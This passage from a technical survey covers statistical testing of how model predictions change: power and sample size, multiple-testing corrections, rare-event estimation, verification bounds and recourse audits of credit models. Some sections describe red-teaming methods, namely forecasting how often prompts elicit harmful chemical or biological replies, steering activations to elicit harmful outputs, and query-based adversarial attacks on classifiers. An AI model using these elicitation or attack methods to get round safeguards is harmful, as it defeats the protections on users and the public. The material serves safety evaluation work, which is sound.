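The power of a test is the probability that it detects a low rate when the rate is low. It depends on how far the true rate lies below the threshold. Cheon and colleagues call this distance the margin $\delta$. A tester who wants power of at least $1 - \beta$ for people with $\rho(x) \le \tau - \delta$ has to choose a large enough $n$. The table gives the probability of claiming "below 0.1" at $\alpha = 0.05$.

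| Draws | Most hits allowed | True rate 0.01 | True rate 0.05 | True rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 75% | 23% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 4 | over 99% | 44% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 12 | over 99% | 80% | 3.2% |

The claim is false in the last column, so those figures are error rates and should stay under 5%. The minimum of 29 draws is a poor choice if many people may have rates near 0.05, because the test would miss more than three quarters of them.

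More draws can lower the test's power. Between 29 and 45 draws, the test allows no hits, and each extra draw is another chance to get one. For a true rate of 0.05, power falls from 23% at 29 draws to 10% at 45. At 46 draws, the test allows one hit, and power rises to 32%. Cheon and colleagues' formula accounts for this by returning a sample size beyond which power stays at or above the target.

Failing to reject $H_0$ is not evidence that the rate is above $\tau$. Suppose that one of 29 draws is a hit. The tester can't claim that the rate is below 0.1, because the one-sided upper limit is 0.153. But the corresponding lower limit is 0.002, so the rate could also be far below 0.1. To claim that the rate is above $\tau$, she has to run the opposite test, which requires the lower limit $B_{\alpha}(k,\, n-k+1)$ to exceed $\tau$. With 100 draws and $\tau = 0.1$, 4 or fewer hits show that the rate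 is below the threshold, and 16 or more show that it is above. Anything from 5 to 15 hits supports neither claim, and the tester should report the result as inconclusive.

This matters because an undecided result usually benefits someone. When a lender tests for applicants who have almost no route to approval, rejecting $H_0$ is bad news for the lender. With 20 draws per person and $\tau = 0.1$, the test can't flag anyone, so the lender could truthfully report that it flagged no one. A platform that has to show that its bot detector is hard to evade needs to reject $H_0$, which it can't do with too few draws. An auditor should therefore ask for the sample size and the power before treating a low count of failures as good news.

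### The German credit experiment

Cheon and colleagues checked their procedure on a case where they could calculate the right answer. They used a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants and an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Every feature is discrete. Their rules allow nine features, such as having a guarantor or a savings account, to change directly, and each applicant can reach at most 1,152 points. They could therefore list all the points with the method of Kothari and colleagues and compute the true $\rho(x)$ for each person.

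They then estimated the same rates from samples of different sizes, with $\tau = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and a margin of 0.05. With 30 draws, the estimates were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The test wrongly certified a rate as below 0.1 in at most 0.1% of cases, and it detected 88.0% of the predictions whose true rate was 0.05 or less.

The experiment is a useful check that the software and the theory agree, but the detection rate reflects these applicants more than the test. With 30 draws, the test allows no hits, so it detects a person whose true rate is exactly 0.05 only $0.95^{30}$, or 21%, of the time. The average can only reach 88% if most of the people it covers have rates very close to zero. On a dataset with more people at rates of 3% to 5%, the same 30 draws would miss far more. Similarly, false alarms were rare because few applicants can have had true rates just above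 0.1, where they are likely.

The error also varies between applicants, which the average doesn't show. An estimate from 30 draws misses by about 7 percentage points on average for a person whose true rate is 0.5, but it is exact for a person whose prediction is the same on every draw. A tester who relies on individual estimates should look at the interval for each person.

### Testing many people at once

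The 5% chance of a false claim applies to each test separately. Suppose a lender runs the 29-draw test on 5,000 denied applicants, and 1,000 of them have a true rate of exactly 0.1. The test will falsely certify about 47 of those 1,000 as below the threshold. If their true rate were 0.2, it would falsely certify one or two. The number of errors therefore depends on how many people are close to the threshold, which the lender doesn't know in advance.

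The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$. The probability of one or more false claims among the $m$ tests is then at most $\alpha$. The minimum sample size grows only with the logarithm of $m$. For a threshold of 0.1, a tester needs at least 29 draws to test one person, 94 draws each to test 1,000 people, and 110 draws each to test 5,000. The correction reduces power more for people with a few hits.

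Holm's method gives the same protection and never makes fewer detections. It uses each test's p-value, which here is the probability of getting $k$ or fewer hits if the rate were exactly $\tau$. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both methods remain valid when the tests are correlated, so a tester can run many models on one shared sample.

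Sometimes a few false claims are acceptable. A lender who wants a list of applicants for a loan officer to review may only care that most of the names belong on it. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. The tester finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest of the $m$ p-values is at most $i\alpha/m$, and accepts the claims with the $i$ smallest p-values. For a list of 800 applicants produced at $\alpha = 0.05$, the lender can expect about 40 wrong names at most. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way. Cheon and colleagues apply this method to their tests of language models. For the rearrest predictions, they only mention that a correction for multiple tests could be added to obtain a formal guarantee.

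The same issue arises when a tester runs several interaction models for one person because she is unsure which is right. Suppose the target is an approval and she has four candidate models. Cheon and colleagues distinguish a *consensus* of harm, where the rate is below $\tau$ under every interaction model, from a *possibility* of harm, where it is below $\tau$ under at least one. To claim a consensus, she needs all four tests to reject. She doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because if the claim is false, the rate is at least $\tau$ under some model, and the test for that model wrongly rejects with probability at most $\alpha$. To claim a possibility, she needs only one rejection, so she has to correct for running four tests. At $\tau = 0.1$, the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum from 29 draws to 42.

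### One person or a whole population

All of these tests concern $\rho(x)$ for a particular input. A company that deploys a model may care more about the average over everyone it serves,

$$\bar\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\rho(x)\big],$$

where $D$ is the population that the inputs come from. This is much cheaper to estimate. The tester picks a person at random, draws one change for that person, queries the model, and moves on to somebody else. With 402 people and one draw each, she gets a 95% interval for $\bar\rho$ no wider than 0.1. Testing 5,000 people separately with 29 draws each takes 145,000 queries.

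But the average doesn't show who is affected. If $\bar\rho$ is 0.25 for approval after a denial, every applicant might have a one-in-four rate, or a quarter of them might be approved after any change and the rest never. A regulator worried about people being shut out of credit needs to distinguish these cases, and sampling more people with one draw each can't do that. Individual tests are limited too, because a guarantee for one applicant implies nothing about the next.

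A tester usually estimates the share of people whose rate is below $\tau$ by counting how many individual tests reject, so the tests' errors carry over into the estimate. If 20% of applicants truly have rates of 0.05 or less and the test detects 88% of them, this group will contribute 17.6 percentage points to the estimate instead of 20. With lower power, the gap will be larger. Counting everyone with no hits as having a fixed prediction overestimates how many people have one, because a person with a true rate of 0.02 gets no hits in 29 draws more than half the time.

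### Repeated draws from the same input

To estimate a population average, testers often draw several changes or outputs per input, because new inputs are harder to obtain. They then tend to analyse all the draws as if they were independent. In their language-model tests, for example, Cheon and colleagues generated several replies to each of 440 harmful prompts under every kind of rewording, and pooled all the replies into one binomial count. But they calculated the required sample size by assuming that each draw comes with its own randomly chosen prompt.

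Replies to the same prompt resemble each other. If a model almost always refuses one prompt and almost always complies with another, then the fifth reply to each adds very little. The within-input correlation $r$ measures this resemblance. It is 0 if knowing the prompt doesn't help to predict whether a reply is a hit, and 1 if all replies to a prompt agree. With $m$ inputs and $c$ draws from each, the draws carry as much information about $\bar\rho$ as

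$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m\,c}{1 + (c-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect.

Suppose there are 5 replies for each of the 440 prompts and the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.8. The design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.8 = 4.2$, so the 2,200 replies carry about as much information as 524 independent draws. If $\bar\rho$ is around 0.4, a tester who treats the replies as independent will report a margin of error of 2.0 percentage points instead of 4.2. Her p-values will also be too small, and she may claim that the model is below a threshold when the data don't support it.

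Collecting more replies per prompt hardly helps. One reply per prompt gives an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 440, and even an unlimited number can't raise it above $m/r$, which is 550 here. A tester with a larger budget should therefore add new prompts.

She can estimate $r$ from the data. If $d$ is the probability that two draws from the same input disagree about whether they are hits, then

$$r = 1 - \frac{d}{2\bar\rho(1-\bar\rho)}.$$

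When $\bar\rho = 0.4$ and the correlation is 0.8, two replies to the same prompt disagree 9.6% of the time. She can also avoid the formula by calculating the share of hits for each prompt and analysing the 440 shares as her data. It is also valid to keep one randomly chosen reply per prompt and use the exact interval as before.

All of this assumes that the 440 prompts stand for a larger population of similar prompts. If the tester only wants the average over these 440, the only uncertainty comes from the randomness of the replies to each prompt, because she has tested every prompt. The variance of her estimate is then $1 - r$ times the binomial one, so her 2,200 replies give an estimate as precise as $2{,}200/0.2 = 11{,}000$ independent draws would, and the pooled interval is too wide. Someone ranking models on a fixed benchmark can use this smaller margin of error. A retailer who wants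 to know how a model will respond to its own customers needs the larger one, and even that applies only if the benchmark prompts resemble what those customers will write.

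## Estimating changes too rare for plain sampling

If $n$ draws contain no hit, the exact interval gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the rate at 95% confidence, an approximation known as the rule of three. Showing that a rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million draws without a hit. A smaller sample without a hit is weak evidence, because at a true rate of one in a million, 300,000 draws contain no hit 74% of the time.

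Measuring a rare rate takes more samples than bounding it. The estimate's relative error (its standard error divided by the true rate) is about $1/\sqrt{n\rho}$, so a 10% error takes about 100 hits. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating rare failures, gives about ten million model runs for a rate of $10^{-5}$. The time this takes depends on the model. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) made ten billion draws in about three minutes on a tiny network with six inputs, but five million draws took about an hour on an image classifier with two million parameters. At that speed, measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% would take about 20 hours per image.

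### Importance sampling

A tester who has some idea where the failures are can sample there more often and correct for it afterwards. Let $p(x')$ be the probability of a changed input under the interaction model. The tester draws from another distribution $q$, called the proposal, and weights each hit by the ratio of the two:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_i) \in \hat Y\big]\,\frac{p(x'_i)}{q(x'_i)}, \qquad x'_i \sim q.$$

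If the proposal makes a point 1,000 times as likely as it really is, a hit there counts as a thousandth of a hit.

Suppose that sensor noise has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the output flips when the noise exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million draws. If the tester instead draws 1,000 values from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but centred on 4.75, about half of them flip the output, and the weighted estimate of the flip rate has a relative error of about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 190 million draws for the same relative error.

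Now suppose the output also flips when the noise falls below −4.75. The true rate doubles, but the proposal practically never generates such a value. The estimate stays at one in a million, with the same small apparent error, and nothing in the sample shows that half the failures are missing. If $q$ is zero on part of the failure region, the estimate is too low on average however many draws the tester makes. If $q$ is tiny there but not zero, the estimate is right on average in theory, but nearly every sample of practical size gives too low a value.

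The tester can centre part of the proposal on each failure she knows of and take some draws from the original distribution. If a tenth of the draws come from the original, no importance weight can exceed 10. This still doesn't find a rare failure region that nobody suspected. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) therefore starts with a proposal chosen for broad coverage, then refines it under constraints that control the variance.

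Webb and colleagues reject importance sampling for neural networks because it scales poorly with the number of inputs. The weights multiply across features, so small mismatches compound. If an image has 3,072 numbers with independent normal noise on each, and the proposal widens the noise by just 10%, the average squared weight is about $10^{20}$. The usual rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of draws by this average, so even a billion draws would give an effective sample size far below one.

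### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues instead adapt multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951 that breaks one rare event into several common ones. It needs a score $s(x')$ for how close the model is to changing its output. For a classifier, they use the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class, so the prediction changes when $s(x')$ reaches zero. With levels $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$,

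$$\rho(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big[s(x') \ge L_k \,\big|\, s(x') \ge L_{k-1}\big].$$

The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 changed inputs from the interaction model and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top 10% reach, or at zero if they have already got that far. Record the share of samples at or above the level and discard the rest.
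3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 samples again.
4. Move every copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. The acceptance rule, called Metropolis–Hastings, also keeps the samples in proportion to their probabilities under the interaction model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level is zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

If no change can flip the output, the levels rise slowly without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a rate of zero.

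In an ideal case, a rate of $10^{-6}$ splits into six levels with a probability of 0.1 each. Estimating 0.1 from 1,000 independent samples gives a squared relative error of $0.9/(1{,}000 \times 0.1) = 0.009$. Squared relative errors roughly add when estimates are multiplied, so the relative error of the final estimate is $\sqrt{6 \times 0.009}$, or about 23%. The six levels use 6,000 samples. A plain sample of the same size would contain no hits 99.4% of the time.

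The figure of 6,000 leaves out the moves in step 4, each of which takes another query. The table assumes 100 moves per copy.

| True rate | Levels | Relative error | Queries with splitting | Plain draws for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3 | 16% | 201,000 | 37,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 6 | 23% | 501,000 | 19 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 9 | 28% | 801,000 | 12 billion |

At a rate of one in a thousand, plain sampling takes less compute than splitting. Splitting is more efficient for rarer events because its compute grows with the number of levels, while plain sampling needs ten times as much compute for each added level.

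Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 statements about the network's behaviour had exceptions. Ten billion plain draws found no exception to 8 of the 172. Splitting found an exception to all 172, typically in about three seconds each, and every exception is an input that anyone can check.

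The 23% error is correct only for independent samples, but the copies in step 3 start out identical and become different only as they move. If 1,000 samples at each later level carry as much information as 100 independent ones, the error rises from 23% to about 70%. Moving each copy more times reduces this dependence. Webb and colleagues used up to 1,000 moves per copy for images of handwritten digits and up to 2,000 for small colour photographs, which have about four times as many inputs. The exact interval requires independent draws, so it isn't valid for these samples. A tester can instead repeat the whole procedure, as Webb and colleagues did 30 times, and look at how much the results vary.

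Repeating the splitting runs doesn't reveal a failure region that every run misses. Suppose failures occur in two regions, A and B. Region A has a probability of $10^{-7}$, and scores rise steadily towards it. Region B has a probability of $9 \times 10^{-7}$, but the scores around it are low, as they might be if only a complete sticker on a road sign triggers the failure. Most runs discard the samples near B in the first few levels, so their estimates are close to $10^{-7}$, a tenth of the true value. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) addresses such separate failure regions in engineering by combining splitting, which engineers call subset simulation, with importance sampling.

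Some failures, such as jailbreaks, have no obvious score, so *SCARCE* learns the intermediate events from data. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

### Rare outputs of language models

Sentences are hard to change in small random steps, though pixel values are easy to change this way. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for handling this problem on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a given token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's most likely next token on inputs from a stated distribution. The rates ranged from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$.

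Importance sampling over texts often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. An older method, quadratic logit decomposition, works on activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes before its output. It divides each activation vector into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the rates, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the activations. Their estimates were closer to the true rates on the whole but varied more in accuracy from token to token, with some severe underestimates. They sample from a distribution fitted to the activations, and this distribution can differ from the real one in the rare region of interest.

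Which method was better depended on how errors were penalized. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. A safety auditor may well prefer that bias. The comparison is also less reliable for the lowest rates, because the reference rates came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. At a rate of $10^{-9}$, that many inputs produce about four hits, which gives the reference rate a relative error of nearly 50%.

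Importance sampling is easier when the prompt is fixed and only the reply is random. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who alter a model's activations so that it produces harmful replies more often, then reweight those replies to estimate the original model's rate of harmful replies. The tester can calculate the weights because the probability of each reply is known under both versions of the model.

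### Bounding the rate by proof

A tester who can read the model's parameters can bound a tiny rate without drawing any samples. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from bound propagation, which traces a range of inputs through the network to get guaranteed limits on its output. It yields a linear function $A \cdot x' + d$ that never exceeds the margin between the original class and a rival anywhere in the range. Let $\mu$ be the value of this function at the unchanged input, and suppose it is positive. If the noise on each feature is independent, symmetric and at most $r$ in size, then

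$$\Pr[\text{the rival catches up}] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2r^2\|A\|_2^2}\right).$$

Adding the bounds for all rival classes gives a bound on the probability of any change of class. Tightening the guarantee from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ only requires $\mu$ to be 1.4 times as large.

The bound improves on a worst-case proof because independent errors on many pixels partly cancel. On a digit classifier with 20 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues certified noise of up to 0.049 per pixel with a probability of 99.99%, compared with 0.027 in the worst case. On a seven-layer network for small colour photographs, the gain was only 11%, from 0.0019 to 0.0021. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0021 is about half the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

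As described in the paper, the experiment limits the noise to the worst-case radius, where the prediction can't change at all, so the results for larger radii only make sense if the noise range grew with them. The version for normally distributed noise sets the range at three standard deviations, but with independent noise on 784 pixels, the noise stays within that range on every pixel only 12% of the time. The linear bound doesn't hold outside that range, so the result is an approximation rather than a proof.

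Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, allow the input noise to be unbounded and correlated. They take an ellipsoid that contains the input with probability at least $p$, then use semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, to compute a second ellipsoid that must contain all the corresponding outputs. If every point in the second ellipsoid is acceptable, the output is acceptable with probability at least $p$. The method needs the mean and covariance of the noise, but knowing the full distribution can make the first ellipsoid much smaller when $p$ is close to 1. With two inputs and $p = 0.999999$, it extends 5.3 standard deviations if the noise is known to be normal, but must extend 1,414 standard deviations if the tester knows only the mean and covariance. They tested the method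 at $p = 0.95$ on networks with random weights, two inputs and 10 to 50 neurons, so they give no evidence about rare failures in realistic models.

Proof can also be combined with sampling. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposes using abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing all of a program's possible behaviours at once, to find every region where a failure might occur. Importance sampling then estimates how much of each region really fails. Suppose that these regions have a total probability of $10^{-4}$, and that 3,000 inputs drawn from them in proportion to their probability produce no failure. The rule of three puts the failure rate within the regions below 0.001. Since failure is impossible elsewhere, the overall rate is below $10^{-7}$. Plain sampling would need 30 million draws to show this.

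This combination is attractive because the proof rules out missed regions, which are the main weakness of importance sampling and splitting. It needs a known input distribution and access to the model's parameters, and it saves little if the analysis can't exclude most of the input space. Mangal and colleagues reported no experiments. Their algorithm compares the estimated rate directly with the permitted one, so a tester would have to add a confidence limit before calling the result a guarantee.

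*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) evaluates black-box models with a sampling test that stays valid when the tester checks the results repeatedly and stops once they are clear. The test requires independent draws but makes no assumption about the network. A draw counts as a failure if any class probability moves by at least half the gap between the top two, which is a stricter criterion than requiring the predicted class to stay the same. The paper applies the test to rotation, blur, colour shifts and similar changes, with a permitted failure rate of 5%. A standard 50-layer network passed the rotation test on 54% of 500 photographs, with an average of 5,820 draws per photograph.

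PRoA is unsuited to very rare failures because its margin of error shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$ even when no failures are found. At 95% confidence, PRoA needs about 2,400 draws without a failure to show that the rate is below 5%, while the exact test with a preset sample size needs 59. To show a rate below one in a million, PRoA would need about seven trillion.

### Extrapolating to deployment scale

A company may test a language model on 1,000 prompts and then receive millions from its users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test that small. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability $p$ that a randomly generated reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the responsiveness of a fixed prompt when only the reply is random. A prompt that the model refuses every time in testing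 may still have a $p$ of 0.0001.

They convert each $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the share $S(\psi)$ of prompts above a high score often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Setting $S(\psi) = 1/n$ gives the score to expect from the worst of $n$ prompts, $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$. (The paper's version of this formula has the wrong sign on $b$.) Each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor.

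Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a $p$ of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has a $p$ of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a $p$ of about 0.002, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.017. Low probabilities also add up over many prompts. If a million prompts each have a $p$ of one in a million, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

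To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for Claude models from 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. They are useful for deciding whether a risk deserves more testing, but too imprecise to certify that a rate is below a threshold.

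Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a tester can calculate in a single pass if she can see the model's token probabilities. A reply that gave the same instructions in other words didn't count. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 replies per prompt and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

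They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and suggest that billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and a line fitted to ten points could easily be wrong that far out. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

### Why a low random rate doesn't stop an attacker

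Webb and colleagues warn that their method may miss failures that an adversary could find, because those failures can occupy a region with tiny or zero probability. For example, suppose an image classifier has 3,072 inputs and a flat boundary between two classes. If random noise of total length $r$ is added in a uniformly random direction, its component toward the boundary has a standard deviation of $r/\sqrt{3072}$, or about $r/55$. If the boundary is $0.1r$ away, that component has to be more than 5.5 standard deviations out to cross it, which happens about once in 70 million draws.

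An attacker who aims straight at the same boundary can cross it with a change only a tenth as long as the noise. Anyone who can read the parameters can calculate the direction. An attacker who sees only the output scores can find it in about 3,000 queries by slightly changing one input at a time. Proving by plain sampling that random noise causes a failure less than once in 70 million draws takes about 210 million queries. Because that result wouldn't measure the risk from this attack, repeated attempts by a motivated person need a separate test.

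Searching for failures with optimisation can't replace estimating from random samples. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others by getting stuck or by searching the wrong kind of input.

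## Proving that a person's prediction can or cannot change

A person has *recourse* if some possible change would get her a favourable prediction. Recourse verification means proving either that she has it or that she doesn't. A random sample of her possible changes can show that few of them work, but it can't show that none do, and one that works is enough to give her recourse. Kothari and colleagues verify recourse by listing her entire reachable set and querying the model at every point, which gives the exact value of $\rho^{\max}(x)$.

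### Listing every reachable input

When joint rules link dozens of features, most combinations of changes are invalid, so looping over all of them wastes time. Kothari and colleagues use a solver for mixed-integer programs to produce only the valid ones:

1. Start the list with the current input $x$.
2. Ask the solver for the smallest action that changes something and obeys every rule:

$$\min_a \|a\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in A(x),\; a \neq 0,$$

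where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features.

3. Add $x + a$ to the list. Then add a constraint, known as a no-good cut, that excludes $a$ from later solutions. For whole-number features, it requires each new action to differ from $a$ by at least 1 in total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solver proves that no action remains.

The proof in step 4 allows the method to return "no" instead of abstaining. Since the solver returns the smallest changes first, even a short list covers the inputs closest to $x$. Kothari and colleagues therefore suggest making a short list for everyone and completing it only for people whose short list contains no approval.

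Splitting the features into independent groups, as in the sampling algorithm, reduces the solver's work. The 58-year-old applicant has 84 possible actions if we leave out the unexpected bill. Without groups, the tester solves 84 programs, 83 to find the actions that change something and one to prove that none are left. The applicant's features form three groups with 3, 4 and 7 actions, so solving the groups separately takes 3 + 4 + 7 = 14 programs, but the tester still has to query the model at all 84 combinations. With ten groups of seven actions each, 70 programs would describe a reachable set of 282 million points.

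Enumeration works only if every feature that can change has a finite number of values and the downstream effects are certain. Kothari and colleagues meet the first requirement by dividing continuous features into bands before training, so their proofs are exact for the models they tested.

### A fixed refusal from the most accurate model

Kothari and colleagues illustrate the problem with 150 loan applicants and two yes/no features.

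| Applied before | Aged 60 or over | Repaid | Did not repay | Most accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Deny |

The most accurate model predicts the more common outcome in each row, which is correct for 102 of the 150 people, or 68%. Either feature can change from "no" to "yes" but not back. The 42 people in the last row already have "yes" for both features, so their inputs cannot change. A single query therefore proves that the model will always deny them, including the 15 who repaid their loans.

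Better training wouldn't help, because no model that uses these two features is more accurate than this one. The only way to give the 42 people recourse is to approve them as they are. A model that did this would approve everyone and be right for 90 of the 150, an accuracy of 60%.

### Loopholes and blindspots

Several existing tools suggest changes that would get a denied applicant approved, but they are unreliable tests of whether a prediction can change. Kothari and colleagues describe two ways they fail. A *loophole* is a suggested change that breaks a rule, such as getting younger. Loopholes occur when the search method can't enforce all the rules. For example, a method that moves gradually towards approval can't handle a feature that has to be 0 or 1. A *blindspot* is a case where the tool finds nothing although a valid route exists, so finding nothing doesn't prove that the prediction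 is fixed. Blindspots come from incomplete searches, such as those that consider only combinations of features already present in the data.

They measured both on three public credit datasets, using enumeration to find the right answers. The table shows the share of denied applicants whose predictions could not change. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees.

| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
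|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The type of model does not reliably indicate the rate of fixed predictions. Random forests had the most fixed predictions on two datasets and almost none on the third. The close agreement between logistic regression and XGBoost is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two models may be nearly the same function. Their scores on a standard measure of ranking accuracy differ by about 0.001 or less on each dataset. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* reports the same HELOC rates for logistic regression and random forests, but 53.1% for XGBoost. An auditor therefore has to test the specific model a lender uses.

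DiCE, a tool that works with any model, was an unreliable test of whether a prediction could change. Of the HELOC applicants whom XGBoost denied, 15.2% received a suggested change they could make, 42.1% received one that broke a rule, and 42.7% received none. About half of those who received none had a valid change available, so a failed search by DiCE was poor evidence that a prediction was fixed.

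A tool called AR, which handles only linear models, did better in one respect. It ignores joint rules, so it searches a set of changes that is too large. When it covers that whole set and finds no approval, the real set can't contain one either. On HELOC, AR found no route for 14.1% of the applicants whom logistic regression denied, and all of their predictions were indeed fixed. The other 8.1% with fixed predictions show up only when the tester includes the joint rules. As the earlier comparison of constraints showed, AR appears to find a route for nearly everyone when it applies only the simplest rules. (The paper's main text counts monotonicity among these rules, but its appendix doesn't.)

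### Checking a whole region at once

Proofs for the people in a dataset don't cover a new applicant, who may have a combination of features that nobody in the data has. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) searches for entire groups with fixed predictions. It calls a region of the input space *confined* if everyone in it has a fixed prediction, and *responsive* if everyone in it has recourse. A region that contains both kinds of people is neither. The method looks for confined *boxes*, regions defined by a lower and an upper limit on each feature, such as "aged 21 to 25, with no savings".

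The method works for linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. It treats both the person's current features $x$ and her action $a$ as unknowns, and asks whether any permitted pair leads to approval. Suppose a model approves anyone with at least \$8,000 in savings, nobody can save more than another \$4,000, and the box contains everyone who has \$3,000 or less. In thousands of dollars, an approval would have to satisfy

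$$x \le 3, \qquad a \le 4, \qquad -x - a \le -8.$$

Adding the three inequalities gives $0 \le -1$, which is impossible, so the box is confined.

Farkas' lemma, a result from 1902, guarantees that such a contradiction exists whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. If $z$ contains all the unknowns and the system is $Mz \le b$, then it has no solution exactly when there are multipliers $y$ for which

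$$y \ge 0, \qquad M^\top y = 0, \qquad b^\top y = -1.$$

In the savings example, all three multipliers are 1. Anyone can check such a certificate by multiplying and adding, without trusting the software that found it.

To find the largest confined box, Lawless and colleagues treat its limits as unknowns too. If $u$ replaces the 3 in the example, the solver looks for the largest $u$ that still has a certificate. Among whole numbers the answer is 3, because a person with \$4,000 could reach \$8,000. The program multiplies the unknown limits by the unknown $y$, which makes it quadratic and harder to solve. With many features, the solver maximizes the sum of the shares of each feature's range that the box covers. A single person counts as a box whose upper and lower limits are equal, so if the solver proves that no confined box exists, everyone in the region has recourse.

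Farkas' lemma applies only to continuous unknowns. A certificate is still valid when some features are whole numbers, since ruling out all fractional changes also rules out the whole ones. But the method can miss a confined box if a fractional change would lead to approval. Suppose a model approves people whose yes/no feature is at least 0.5, and switching that feature from 0 to 1 lowers a second feature by 10. The second feature can't go below zero. People who have between 5 and 9 on it can't make the switch, although half a switch would be possible on paper and would get them approved. (In the paper, the example extends to 10, where a full switch does work.)

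Lawless and colleagues prove that this problem can't arise for many common rules, such as fixed bounds, one-hot encoding, and requirements that one feature be at least as large as another, provided that the rules don't overlap in certain ways. For other rules, they fix the values of the features that cause it and look for a certificate for every combination of those values. The HELOC data has two such features, both yes/no, so they need to check only four combinations. Fixing all 42 of its yes/no features would require more than four trillion.

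They compared this method with checking individuals on 155 groups of HELOC applicants, each with the same values for the features that nobody can change. Their proofs showed that 54.2% of the groups were responsive and the rest were mixed. Checking each person in the training data made 91.6% appear responsive, which was wrong for 37.4% of all the groups. Checking 100 random points in each group was wrong for 12.3%. The practical danger was smaller, because only 1.9% of the groups had a person with a fixed prediction who appeared in the separate half of the data used for auditing but could not be found from the training data. Many of the missed points may describe people who will never apply.

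Checking individual points also made some groups appear confined when they were not. Among 20 groups of social media accounts, five appeared confined, but four of those five contained at least one possible account that could change its prediction. An operator relying on those checks could have overlooked a way for bots to escape detection.

### Auditing a sentencing score without data

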